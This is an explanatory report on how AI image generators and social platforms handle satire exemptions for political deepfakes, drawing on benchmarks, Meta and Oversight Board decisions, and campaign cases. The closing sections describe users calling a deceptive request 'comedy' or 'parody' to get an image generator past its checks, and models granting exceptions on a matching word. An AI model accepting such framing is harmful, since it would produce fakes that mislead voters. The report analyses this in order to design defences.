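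Newer models are very good at explaining satire once it has been identified as satire. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models on 100 articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. The models averaged at least 4.9 out of 5 for explaining how the satire worked, and between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the real person or event behind it. Much smaller open models scored about 2 on identification. Another AI model graded the responses without verified answers to check them against, so it may have missed mistakes about Australian news.

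Recognising satire without being told is much harder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news, with the names removed. Its most careful test used 391 sentences that mixed Romanian with English, German, French or Italian. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 families scored between 55.0 and 61.1 per cent on macro-F1, which weights satire and fact equally. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 per cent, and random guessing would score roughly 50.

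An image generator's task is easier in one respect, because a request usually names the target and describes the whole scene. The comparison still suggests that a model's fluent explanation of a joke is weak evidence that it can tell jokes from other content. If a user calls a deceptive request satire, the model may even supply a plausible satirical reading of it.

Across different ways of mixing the languages, GPT-5 mini labelled between 26 and 30 per cent of the factual sentences as satire. If a satire exemption depended on such a label, this kind of error would let deception through. *WISE* notes that classifiers built to separate satire from real news often pick out fake news as well, because satire and fake news share linguistic patterns. Such classifiers may be detecting invention, which satire and deception have in common, rather than satire itself.

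Training on relevant examples helped more than using a stronger general model. After Smădu and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on their material, its score rose from 61.8 to 72.6 per cent, well above that of any of the OpenAI models. A company that wants its checks to recognise satire may therefore have to collect examples.

Models tend to describe what is visible in a picture and miss what it refers to. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on explaining 1,253 Chinese and English memes. Every model covered visible details more reliably than background knowledge. In one example, a model correctly described an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar. It didn't recognise him as the strategist Zhuge Liang mourning Zhou Yu, so it mistook a joke about performative grief for one about political scheming.

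Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with complete explanations for 76.7 per cent of the English memes and 49.9 per cent of the Chinese ones. GPT-5.6 Terra gave complete explanations for 36.5 per cent and 22.3 per cent. The two sets came from different platforms and covered different subjects, so language is not the only possible cause of the lower scores on the Chinese memes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped prepare the answer key and was one of the two judges, which may have raised its scores.

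A little context can make up for some of the knowledge a model lacks. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) had models explain 1,000 Bengali, Hindi and English memes, first alone and then with a short note on the cultural background. With the note, the average score rose from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5, and GPT-5 Nano's score on the Bengali memes rose from 1.98 to 3.64. The study excluded political memes, so the gain for political satire could differ.

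Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common errors on the English and Hindi memes were misidentified people and references, which made up about 40 per cent of its errors in each language. This suggests that a satirist can usefully explain which speech or vote a picture refers to, because a model can check that explanation but not a claim that the user is joking.

Splitting the analysis into steps can also help. In *SatireDecoder*, Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested this on uncaptioned satirical images that each contrasted two scenes. Separate models listed the objects, described the scenes and compared them before a main model interpreted the joke. Human raters judged 71.3 per cent of the interpretations by Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, to be correct with this preparation, up from 61.3 per cent without it.

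Models rank differently in different languages. In *CFMS* (2026), a test of Chinese and English material, the small open model InternVL2.5 identified Chinese metaphors better than GPT-4o (64.0 to 55.5 per cent), but GPT-4o led on English sarcasm. Some cues are also local. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that Nigerians can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, which tests built only from English do not capture. Nigerian satirists could therefore face more refusals than American ones under the same written policy, and an audit in English would not reveal the difference.

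### Applying a written exception

A model that recognises satire must still apply the exemption correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a written policy and asked them to list every rule that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3 per cent when the policies also had exceptions and conditional rules. The test is strict, since a typical case contained about six violations. Almost every model did worse on the policies with exceptions, though those policies were also longer.

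A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, while missing context that ruled the exception out. For a satire exemption, that phrase could be the word "parody" in a request. Models also mistook statements that a speaker had quoted or rejected for the speaker's own views. Satire often has a character voice an opinion in order to ridicule it, so a model that makes this error could block a joke that mocks bigotry because it reads the joke as bigoted.

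GPT-5.5's score on policies with exceptions rose from 35.3 to 51.5 per cent when it judged one rule at a time. A company could therefore have the model decide separately whether a picture meets the condition for satire, before it considers the rest of the policy. The company could also write a condition that the model can check in the picture itself. "The picture contains a visible parody notice" is easier to apply consistently than "the user intends satire", though it protects less satire.

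### When to block

A check that can only estimate the risk of deception needs a rule for acting on the estimate. Let p be the probability that a picture will deceive people. Blocking a picture that would not have deceived anyone causes a loss of C_wrong, the value of the satire. Allowing a picture that does deceive people causes a loss of C_miss. The expected loss is therefore (1 − p) × C_wrong from blocking and p × C_miss from allowing.

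Blocking is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_wrong. Rearranged, this means that the check should block when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01.

The formula does not determine how harmful each kind of error is, and people will disagree about that. An approaching election makes both a miss and a wrongful block more harmful, so the threshold should fall only if the harm from a miss rises by a larger proportion than the harm from a wrongful block.

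The probability that a flagged request is deceptive also depends on how common deceptive requests are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests for political pictures would lead to deception, and that a check flags 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 40 deceptive requests and 190 harmless ones, so about 17 per cent of the flagged requests are deceptive. If the threshold for blocking is 25 per cent, a flag would not justify blocking a request. If 116 of the 1,000 requests were deceptive, which matches the share of realistic attacks in Wack and colleagues' collection of political deepfakes, about 34 per cent of the flagged requests would be deceptive, and a flag would justify blocking.

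The added instruction to Llama is therefore not a general solution. Telling a model to prefer "misinformation" in doubtful cases effectively lowers the threshold. This worked on S-HArM, where misinformation was as common as satire, but it could block a lot of satire in a service where most users are joking. The estimates must also be accurate in real use. The fall from 96.6 to 71.6 per cent in S-HArM shows the risk of setting a threshold on artificial examples alone.

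A company can also change the picture, as OpenAI does when it turns scenes of election interference into cartoons. Suppose that a cartoon deceives nobody and harms an honest satirist a fifth as much as a refusal. If a miss still does three times as much harm as a refusal, converting the picture is always better than blocking it, and better than allowing it unchanged once p exceeds about 0.06. However, a cartoon can still mislead when the lie is in the text, such as a false date.

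### The four test cases at the threshold

The probabilities below are invented to show how the rule works. A company would have to estimate its own from what happens to similar pictures.

| Case | Assumed cost of a miss relative to a wrongful block | Threshold | Assumed probability of deception | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cartoon of a head of state as a baby | 3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | Generate |
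| (b) Photorealistic arrest | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Block or restyle |
| (c) Cloned voice in a video titled "parody" | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Block or add a notice |
| (d) Joke notice with a false polling date | 99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Block |

A check should refuse the baby cartoon only if wrongly allowing it would be more than 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it.

For the arrest picture, even a sincere statement that it is satire would not lower the probability much, because the statement does not change what later viewers see. The satirist can lower the probability by changing the picture. If the arresting officers were circus clowns, the probability might fall to 0.05, and the check should allow the picture.

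A generator cannot rely on the title of the video in case (c). If the maker builds a notice into the video itself, and this lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.15, the decision changes from block to allow. For a candidate's voice in the last days of a campaign, a company might decide that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block. The threshold would then be 0.10, and even the version with the notice would be blocked.

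The polling notice has a low probability of deception in this example, but wrongly allowing it could do so much harm that the check should still block it. The version that invites people to vote on 31 February passes even this strict threshold if the probability that it misleads anyone is 0.002. To allow it, the check has to detect that the date does not exist instead of flagging the words "vote" and "date".

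## How platforms apply the exemption to posted content

A satire exemption may protect a post from deletion but not from a label. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, exempts some satire from its ban on hateful content but not from its labels for realistic fakes. X has a satire exemption for posts and separate rules for parody accounts. YouTube considers parody among other factors when someone asks it to remove an AI-generated likeness.

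### The rules on four platforms

The satire test in Meta's *Hateful conduct* standard allows an otherwise banned post only if its purpose is to ridicule or criticise the offensive elements, either by satirising them or by presenting them as another party's views. A cartoon that gives a politician a racist line passes if it mocks the politician for saying it, but not if it mocks the people the line insults. The poster doesn't have to add a label. The test refers to Meta's content rules in general, but it appears on the page about hateful conduct, so a satirist can't be sure it applies to the other rules.

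Meta's rule on realistic fakes, part of its *Misinformation* standard, has no satire exemption. Anyone who posts realistic video or audio that was digitally created or altered must disclose this with Meta's AI-disclosure tool, and Meta may penalize those who don't. Meta may also add its own label to a realistic image, video or recording that creates "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter. The standard mentions satire only in its introduction, as a common and harmless reason for saying something untrue, and gives the example "My husband just won Husband of the Year."

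Under Meta's *Community Standards*, the company also sometimes leaves up satirical posts that break a rule because they are newsworthy, after weighing the public interest against the risk of harm.

X's rule on manipulated media exempts memes and satire unless they cause significant confusion about whether the media is authentic. In January 2025, X introduced a "parody account" label that appears on an account's profile and posts. From 10 April 2025, it also required parody, fan and commentary accounts to begin their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake", which stays visible when a phone screen cuts off the end of the name. It also barred these accounts from using the same profile picture as the person they imitate. These account rules would not have helped viewers of the Harris video, because neither Kohls nor Musk was posing as Harris.

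Gao, Ahmed and colleagues collected the AI rules of 40 social media platforms in spring 2025 for *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). YouTube required creators to disclose realistic AI-made or altered scenes, but not animation or anything clearly unrealistic. A lifelike parody therefore needed a disclosure. YouTube also warned that it would remove some synthetic media even if the creator had labelled it.

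People who find an AI fake of themselves on YouTube can ask the company to remove it on privacy grounds. YouTube then considers whether the video is parody or satire, whether viewers can identify the person, and whether the person is a public figure, in which case it may set a higher bar for removal. Parody therefore helps the creator's case but doesn't guarantee the video stays up. Gao and colleagues quote YouTube's plans for software that finds AI videos of a person's face. A politician with access to it could request the removal of parodies they would otherwise have missed.

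TikTok also required users to disclose realistic AI content and did not let them remove labels it had added automatically. Its advertising policy, which does not cover ordinary posts, exempts humour, parody or satire used "to critique or comment on misinformation". An advertiser may therefore joke about a false claim but may not spread the claim as a joke, which is similar to Meta's test for hateful content.

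### Facebook's deepfake ban

Meta's first rule on deepfakes explicitly exempted satire. On 6 January 2020 the company, then called Facebook, announced that it would remove videos that met two conditions. The video had to be a product of AI, and the editing had to be invisible to an average person and likely to make someone think the subject had said words they never said (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media*, 2020). The ban did not apply to parody or satire, or to video "edited solely to omit or change the order of words" (Reuters, 2020).

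Critics mainly objected to how little the ban covered. MIT Technology Review called the exceptions a "whopping get-out clause". Facebook told Reuters that it would leave up a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that her opponents had doctored without AI to make her seem to slur her words.

The satire exemption later disappeared from the written rule. The version in Meta's Misinformation standard before the 2024 changes contains the same two conditions but doesn't mention parody. Moderators may have continued to allow satire, but a user appealing a removal could not have cited an exemption in the rule.

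### The "Two Buttons" decision

A cartoon posted in December 2020 revealed the same problem in Facebook's rule on hate speech. A user in the United States had adapted a popular meme in which a sweating character has to choose between two buttons, replacing the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

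One of the two moderators who reviewed the post called it hate speech, and the other called it cruel to victims. Facebook removed it for being cruel to victims. When the user appealed, Facebook upheld the removal as hate speech but never told the user that the reason had changed. Facebook argued that the second button accused a whole people of being criminals, and that the sweating character could be either condemning the two statements or embracing them.

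The Oversight Board overturned the removal in 2021. In its *"Two buttons" meme* decision, the Board explained that people normally use this meme to expose a contradiction, not to support either option. The flag pointed to the Turkish government, which denies the genocide, and the user had added a "thinking face" emoji that often signals sarcasm. A majority concluded that the post mocked the denial and fell under the exception for content that condemns hatred, and thought Facebook's satire exemption could also cover it. A minority found the user's intention too unclear.

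Users could not have known about that satire exemption because Facebook had left it out of its Community Standards. The company had dropped a broader exception for humour after a civil rights audit in July 2020 and told the Board it could not define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire, which it defined as irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions".

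The Board's ruling on a post binds the company, but its wider recommendations do not. It recommended that Facebook:

- publish the satire exemption;
- give moderators enough time, and access to local staff, to judge satire in context;
- let users say in an appeal that an exception applies;
- give those appeals priority for human review;
- tell users which rule it had actually enforced.

Meta restored the post and agreed to publish the exemption, according to Meta's *Case on a comment related to the Armenian people* (2021). It also promised a new framework for assessing satire, based on more than 20 consultations with comedians, satirical publications, academics and others. Those consulted told Meta that intent is essential but hard to judge, and that true satire does not "punch down". Only regional and specialist teams would use the framework, because Meta could not immediately have its ordinary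 moderators make such assessments. Meta reported carrying out the recommendation on satire procedures only in part, according to a later Oversight Board decision.

Meta's private definition required moderators to work out what the maker intended, whereas the test it published depends on how the joke treats the offensive material. A moderator can apply the published test to the Turkish cartoon without knowing anything about the user, because the drawing attributes both statements to Turkey and ridicules it for making them together. The moderator still has to know Turkey's position on the genocide. The published test also leaves out punching down, which would have required moderators to judge whether the satirist had more power than the target.

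Mistakes continued after Meta published the test. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerned an Instagram post with an invented X thread in which Musk reacts to offensive content. Meta removed the post under its rules on dangerous individuals and organisations, and restored it only after the Board asked about it. The satire test is in a different rule, so a moderator applying these rules might be less likely to look for satire.

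### The altered Biden video

The second important decision changed how Meta treats realistic parody, although the post in question was not satire. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted an edited clip of President Biden with his adult granddaughter. In the original, he puts an "I Voted" sticker on her shirt where she indicated and kisses her on the cheek. The edit made him appear to touch her chest inappropriately, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile".

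Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2023) explains why Meta left the post up. The deepfake ban did not apply because the editor had only cut the footage, without AI, and had not made Biden appear to say anything he hadn't said. The bullying rule did not apply either, because it allowed people to accuse any adult of a crime.

On 5 February 2024, the Oversight Board agreed in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) that the post broke no rule, but it criticised the rule itself. According to Atlanta Black Star's *Meta’s Oversight Board Blasts Facebook Policy Allowing Altered Clip of Biden* (2024), the Board called the policy "incoherent" and too focused on how people make content rather than the harm it does. It asked Meta to cover audio as well as video, invented actions as well as invented speech, and fakes made by any method. It also asked Meta to specify which harms the rule should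 prevent, such as interference with the right to vote.

The Board recommended that Meta stop deleting manipulated media that broke no other rule, and label it instead. Meta would attach the label to the image or video itself and apply it to every identical copy. On X, a label like this could have stayed on Kohls's Harris video when Musk shared it.

Meta accepted all three recommendations. It planned to start labelling AI content in May 2024 and, in July, to stop removing posts solely under the old video rule. It also cited a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, in which 82 per cent favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. Kohls's video fits that description, but the survey result doesn't show whether respondents would have wanted the same warning on an obvious joke.

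This change both helped and hurt satirists. Meta no longer removes a realistic parody merely for being a deepfake, so a parody that breaks no other rule doesn't need an exemption from that ban. But the labels cover more types of content than the ban did, and Meta doesn't exempt satire from them. The EU's AI Act lets a satirical magazine choose a discreet disclosure, whereas on Facebook the magazine has to use Meta's tool.

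A label may weaken a joke, but most satirists are still better off with a label than with deletion, which prevents anyone from seeing the joke. In a comment quoted by the Oversight Board (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union argued that some manipulated media, including parody and satire, "add value to public discourse".

### Labels and provenance in the Board's 2026 decisions

By 2026 the Oversight Board thought Meta was labelling far too little. Its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) concerns a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa, posted during the June 2025 war by a page posing as a news source. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it, and an automated referral to outside fact-checkers also had no result. After the Board took the case, Meta decided it was too late for a label to be useful, but the Board ruled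 that the post should have had one.

The case had nothing to do with satire, but the decision describes in detail how the labels work. Meta has three:

- "AI Info" appears automatically on still images that carry the metadata many AI tools add, and on anything the user has disclosed as AI-made.
- "High Risk" is for digitally altered content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it.
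- "High Risk AI" requires reliable signs of AI as well, and also needs a decision by those teams.

At the time of the decision, Meta could not automatically label video or audio. An honest cartoonist's AI drawing could get a label without anyone reviewing it, while a realistic video from someone who didn't disclose using AI would get none unless the post reached the right team. A rule against deception should do the opposite. The labels for satire are at least mild, since they don't automatically reduce a post's reach, though people who try to reshare a post with a high-risk label may see a warning.

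Some Board members wanted Meta to also reduce the distribution of posts with high-risk labels. That would slow the spread of a fake like the Haifa video, but it would also make labelling mistakes much more harmful to satire, because a wrongly labelled parody would lose part of its audience as well as some of its surprise. The full Board did not recommend this, and repeated that misleading people is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression. That principle helps satirists whose jokes are believed by some people.

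The Board asked Meta to use the high-risk labels much more often and to improve its detection of AI video and audio. It also asked for provenance data that users can see. It said Meta should adopt Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording how a file was made, and include both these credentials and invisible watermarks in everything its own AI tools produce. The Board admitted that users can easily strip this metadata before they post.

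A second decision in 2026, the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, concerned a video that imitated a private woman with her underwear visible. The Board ordered Meta to remove it and repeated its request for Content Credentials. It also held that AI impersonation is "non-consensual by default", but its recommendation applies only to sexualised impersonation, where consent is the central issue. Applied to all impersonation, the phrase would make nearly every political parody a violation.

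### What the enforcement records show

Published records barely show how often platforms wrongly remove satire. The best figures come from the appeal option that Meta added after "Two Buttons", which lets users explain why they think a removal was wrong. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board's Impact on Meta*, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of the users who appealed gave a reason, and one in three of those chose "it was a joke", which amounts to about 1.9 million appeals that month.

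The option that users chose in these 1.9 million cases refers only to a joke, so the figure should not be read as a count of satire. Meta dropped its exception for humour in 2020, and a joke is now exempt only if it is also satire. Some users presumably chose the option because it sounded like the most promising excuse. Meta and the Board also describe the figures differently. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) gives a total of more than 7.3 million appeals and says that users could give a reason under any policy, whereas the Board describes the appeals as being about hate speech.

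Neither the Board nor Meta reports the most useful figure, which is how many of the appeals that cited a joke succeeded. Meta would have restored about 93,000 posts in a month if 5 per cent succeeded, and about 560,000 if 30 per cent did. Meta has recorded each user's reason for appealing, so it could publish the success rate for each reason without collecting new data.

Platforms' transparency reports normally group removals, appeals and restored posts by policy area. A satirical post that Meta removes as hate speech and later restores therefore counts as a hate speech error, with no label identifying it as satire. The EU's public database of moderation decisions is more detailed, since platforms must give a reason for each restriction and state whether software made the decision, but it has no category for satire either. It also contains only restrictions, so it omits posts that moderators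 correctly recognise as jokes and leave up.

X's Community Notes come closest to a public record of disputed satire. A contributor who writes a note can mark the post as satire that people might mistake for fact, or as clearly satirical and not misleading. X publishes these marks, and Skoularikis and colleagues used them to build their dataset. The marks record volunteers' opinions of a post rather than the actions of X's moderators, but an auditor could still use them to find posts on which people disagreed.

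| Record | Information about satire | Satire appeals or reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's appeal option | How many users said "it was a joke" | Appeals, but no published success rate |
| Platform transparency reports | No separate count | Not separated from other content |
| EU database of moderation decisions | No separate category | No |
| Community Notes on X | Separate marks for misleading and clear satire | No |
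| Oversight Board decisions | Full reasons in selected cases | Individual reversals, but no rate |

The Board's decisions explain errors best but can't show how common they are, because the Board picks a few cases from a very large number of appeals. The Board has asked Meta to report how many high-risk labels Meta applied in each quarter of 2026, and said Meta should not withhold the figures merely because nobody knows how much unlabelled content there is for comparison. The request doesn't cover satire, so an auditor would also need to know how many labels users disputed on the grounds that the post was a joke, and how many of those labels Meta removed.

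### Whether AI content needs its own rules

The Board wants Meta to write a Community Standard just for AI content, but some philosophers think a platform should apply the same rules however content is made. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) quotes this argument from Fisher, Howard and Kira, who point out that fake audio of a politician is just as likely to disrupt an election whether it was made with or without AI. The platform should therefore judge content by the harm it does.

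Brown thinks this "seems right" but adds an objection. Before generative AI, most people who thought Donald Trump served Chinese interests could only say so, but now anyone can make a convincing picture of him kowtowing to Xi Jinping. Platforms had few rules for realistic fictional scenes because such scenes were rare, so applying the old rules equally may leave a gap. Brown's example also applies to satire, since the picture could be either an exaggerated criticism of Trump's policy or a false report of an event.

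The Board wants a separate standard because Meta's disclosure rules are part of its rules on misinformation. This mixes measures against deception with measures that simply tell people where content came from, although much AI content deceives nobody. This matters particularly to satirists, because disclosing a parody under a misinformation rule makes it look like an offence. Meta's Misinformation standard still contained the disclosure rule in November 2026.

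The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In the Biden case, the Board itself asked for a rule that applied regardless of how content was made, and it wants the new standard to cover provenance, labels and disclosure while keeping the rules on harm. Most platforms with published AI rules already combine the two approaches. Gao and colleagues found that 25 of their 40 platforms explicitly applied existing content rules to AI material, and 18 of those also had measures to disclose or label it.

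This division makes sense for satire. An exemption from removal should not depend on the tool, because a human impressionist and a voice clone can make the same joke and fool the same listener. A rule limited to AI let through the misleading Biden video, which was edited with only ordinary software. But a platform that wants to tell users when a harmless picture was made with AI needs a specific rule for disclosure, because a general rule against deception gives no reason to label it.

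Labels carry a political risk too. Chomanski and Lauwaert, whom Brown discusses, oppose laws that require labels on AI-made political content because governments would look harder for AI in messages they disliked. A platform's voluntary label avoids that danger, but Meta's high-risk labels give its staff similar discretion. Staff decide which political fakes are risky enough to label, and the public can't check whether they treat jokes about one party more harshly. The quarterly totals that the Board wants would help the public check this only if Meta broke them down by the politician or party shown.

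### The four test cases on the platforms

A cartoon of a head of state as a baby needs no disclosure under Meta's, YouTube's or TikTok's rules because it doesn't look real. Meta may still add an "AI Info" label automatically if the file has kept its metadata, but the label wouldn't spoil the joke. The satire test matters only if the cartoon breaks another rule. For example, Meta could remove it as hateful if it ridicules the leader's religion. But the test should protect a cartoon that mocks the leader's prejudice by showing him babbling insults about a religion.

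Meta's rules leave a gap for the photorealistic arrest image, because users must disclose realistic video and audio but not still images. A label therefore depends on metadata or on a decision by Meta's policy team. Meta would be unlikely to remove the image, since its bullying rule allowed people to accuse adults of crimes when the company assessed the Biden video. On X, the image would probably cause significant confusion without a caption and so lose the satire exemption. If someone turned it into a YouTube video, the creator would have to disclose it, and the politician could ask YouTube to remove it. The creator could then cite parody, but would have a weak case unless something in the video made the joke clear.

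The "parody" title on the cloned-voice video is most useful on X, where it helps to show that the post should not confuse people about authenticity. It doesn't replace the disclosure that Meta and YouTube require. X had no such requirement when Gao and colleagues collected its rules. On Facebook, the video could also get a "High Risk AI" label shortly before an election, even if the maker had disclosed everything, because the label depends on the risk to the public. A repost without the title would have a much weaker claim to X's exemption, while Meta could reasonably treat both copies alike if the label is on the video itself.

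Meta removes false information about the date of a vote if it is likely to interfere with people's ability to take part, and the rule does not exempt satire. Even if the satire test from the hateful conduct page applied, a notice giving one party's supporters the wrong date would fail it, because the notice uses the false date without mocking it. A cartoon in which an official lies to his opponents about the date would have a better case for passing, because it attributes the lie to him in order to criticise voter suppression. Meta would still have reason to remove the cartoon if the date was plausible and easy to crop out of it.

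## How the exemption is exploited and whether labels prevent it

A satire exemption gives people who post deceptive fakes a reason to call them satire, and that claim is hard to disprove. American campaigns published many realistic fakes of politicians in 2025 and 2026, but hardly anyone has shown that a campaign claimed satire in bad faith. The labeling of these fakes is better documented, and labels were often missing, faint or late.

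### Claiming satire after a complaint

The simplest abuse is to post a fake without comment and call it a joke when somebody objects. WITNESS described this "just joking!" defence. Elon Musk's late explanation that the Harris video was satire resembled it, although no public evidence shows that he meant to fool anyone.

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York in 2026, used the defence on a larger scale. *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he posted at least 17 videos with apparent AI content between January and mid-July. Many showed Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. New York requires a disclosure on "materially deceptive media" in political communications but exempts parody and satire. Many of the videos disclosed the use of AI at the end, and some did not disclose it.

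Hochul's campaign called the adverts "straight up lying", according to ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026). Blakeman replied that they were political satire, like the work of late-night comedians. In August the chair of the state's Democratic Party filed a complaint about the adverts with the Board of Elections, objecting in part that public matching funds were helping to pay for them.

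Blakeman's defence is convincing for the videos that show Hochul and Mamdani as *South Park* characters, furniture movers or basketball players, because nobody would think they were real. It is weaker for adverts that imitate Hochul's face and voice and have her discuss policy. One voter told ABC7 New York after watching the adverts that they used AI "to trick people". A regulator should judge each video separately, even if the campaign calls the whole series satire.

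Claiming satire only after a complaint is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest satirist may also see no need to explain a joke sooner. New York doesn't require satirists to label their work, so a missing label there is also weak evidence of intent.

### Disclaimers that viewers miss

A sponsor can also disclose a fake in a way that few viewers will notice. On 17 October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, posted a 30-second deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The fake Schumer grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us", apparently about the government shutdown. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) traced the words to an interview in Punchbowl News, which had published them only as text. In the interview, Schumer went on to explain that his party had prepared for a fight over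 health care, but the advert left that out.

The advert had a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" mark in the bottom right corner. YouTube added its own label for altered or synthetic content. The committee said that the words were Schumer's own and that the video let voters see and hear him say them, but it didn't claim that the video was satire. Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have printed the quotation over a photograph instead.

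In March 2026 the committee went further with an 85-second deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The fake Talarico reads out old posts by the real Talarico. Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, found that it also praises them in remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", which there is no evidence Talarico ever made. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) quotes another remark, "So true. So true."

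A narrator calls the advert a "dramatic reading", and "AI GENERATED" stays on screen for almost all of it. But the text is easy to read for only about eight of the 85 seconds, near the start and at the end, and is smaller and fainter for more than a minute in between. Farid, a forensics expert, told Dale that he did not notice the label when he first watched the video, so an ordinary viewer scrolling through a feed will probably miss it too.

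Even a viewer who reads the label learns only that the pictures and voice are synthetic, not which words come from real posts and which were invented. The NRSC said in its press release that it had used AI to "visualize Talarico reading his own words", which is true of the posts but not of the invented remarks. A source familiar with the committee's thinking had no comment when Dale asked about the additions.

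In the Republican Senate primary, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, ran an advert that showed his rival John Cornyn dancing happily with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. A disclaimer in small text at the end called some of the footage AI "satire that does not represent real events". The dance was a joke about Cornyn having called Crockett his "dance partner", and The Texas Tribune (2026) noted other clear signs that the footage was AI-generated, such as unnatural movements and faceless people in the background. The claim of satire is therefore plausible, but anyone who stopped watching early never saw the disclaimer. It would also have come too late under the European Commission's guidelines.

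### Reposts without the label

Someone who wants to deceive can also take another person's honest satire and remove the label. The TikTok account that posted the fake explosion in Iran did much the same with a clip openly marked as AI, and Musk's repost of the Harris video had a similar effect, whatever he intended.

A good label for satire has to be visible and part of the picture, because placement largely determines whether it survives reposting. A title or caption disappears when someone downloads the video and posts it again. A platform's own label, such as YouTube's on the Schumer advert, does not follow the file to another site. Text at the end is easily lost when the video is shortened. A mark in the corner of every frame remains unless someone crops or covers it. The committee's faint mark was more likely to survive a repost than Kohls's title, although the title was much easier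 to notice.

News organisations face the same risk when they report on fakes. Donald Trump's account posted an AI image of Harris addressing a Soviet-style convention, and NPR (2024) republished it with a border identifying it as AI. A copy taken from the article would keep the warning unless someone cropped the picture.

### Humour as cover for hatred and harassment

Some people use a joke to make hateful material look harmless. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) examines AI images connected with /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Gaba and De Cristofaro collected about 900 images from April to July 2024. More than 800 came from an X account known for sharing material from the board, and about 100 came from threads tagged "memetic warfare general". They used a software detector and a manual review to narrow the collection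 to 66 different AI-made images.

Of these, 28.8 per cent (about 19 images) contained racist elements, the same share contained antisemitic ones, and 9.1 per cent (six images) used Nazi imagery. An image could count in more than one category. Many of the hateful images imitated cheerful styles. One mocked Jewish families by imitating the poster of a Pixar family film, and another showed Hitler in sunglasses like a figure on a 1980s poster. Gaba and De Cristofaro describe a post on the board that combined fascist symbols with popular memes to make extremist ideas seem normal.

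The sample is small, most of it came from one account that had already selected the images, and the detector may have missed others, so the percentages do not describe /pol/ as a whole or AI satire in general. The study also did not test whether the humour helped anyone avoid moderation. The 4chan board has almost no moderation, so the joke is more useful as an excuse when someone posts the picture on a stricter platform.

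Meta's satire test works fairly well on the Pixar imitation, because the picture repeats an antisemitic stereotype without criticising it. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to Dieudonné's show.

Harassment is harder to recognise because satire often humiliates its target. Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, posted an AI video using Governor Gretchen Whitmer's likeness. According to News From The States, critics pointed out that prosecutors had charged a man days earlier with threatening to kill her. On the day of the post, a court also overturned a conviction connected with an earlier plot to kidnap her. Nesbitt's campaign replied that politicians responsible for the state's decline should not escape accountability. The timing alone does not make the video a threat. But the critics worried that the video might encourage violence, not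 that viewers would think it was real, so a disclosure label would not have satisfied them.

### Comedy as a reason to generate

A user who wants a picture to deceive people can also tell the image generator that the picture is for a comedy. There is little public evidence of how often this happens or how often it works. Requests and refusals stay in the companies' logs, and outsiders normally see only the finished picture. Gaba and De Cristofaro found that users of the board exchanged advice on AI tools, but they analysed images rather than requests, and the images don't show whether a user claimed to be joking.

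The excuse probably works sometimes. Zhang and colleagues observed models applying exceptions too readily, and such a model could accept the word "comedy" as sufficient. A company can reduce the risk by ignoring the claimed purpose and asking whether the finished picture would fool someone who saw it without explanation.

Many people who use AI to deceive don't need to claim that their request is satire. A picture of a politician at a hospital is harmless until someone adds a false caption about an illness. Gaba and De Cristofaro cite Marchal and colleagues' study of about 200 incidents of AI misuse between January 2023 and March 2024, in which common methods such as faking a person's likeness required little technical skill. A stricter satire exemption for image requests would not stop people who ask for an ordinary picture and lie about it later.

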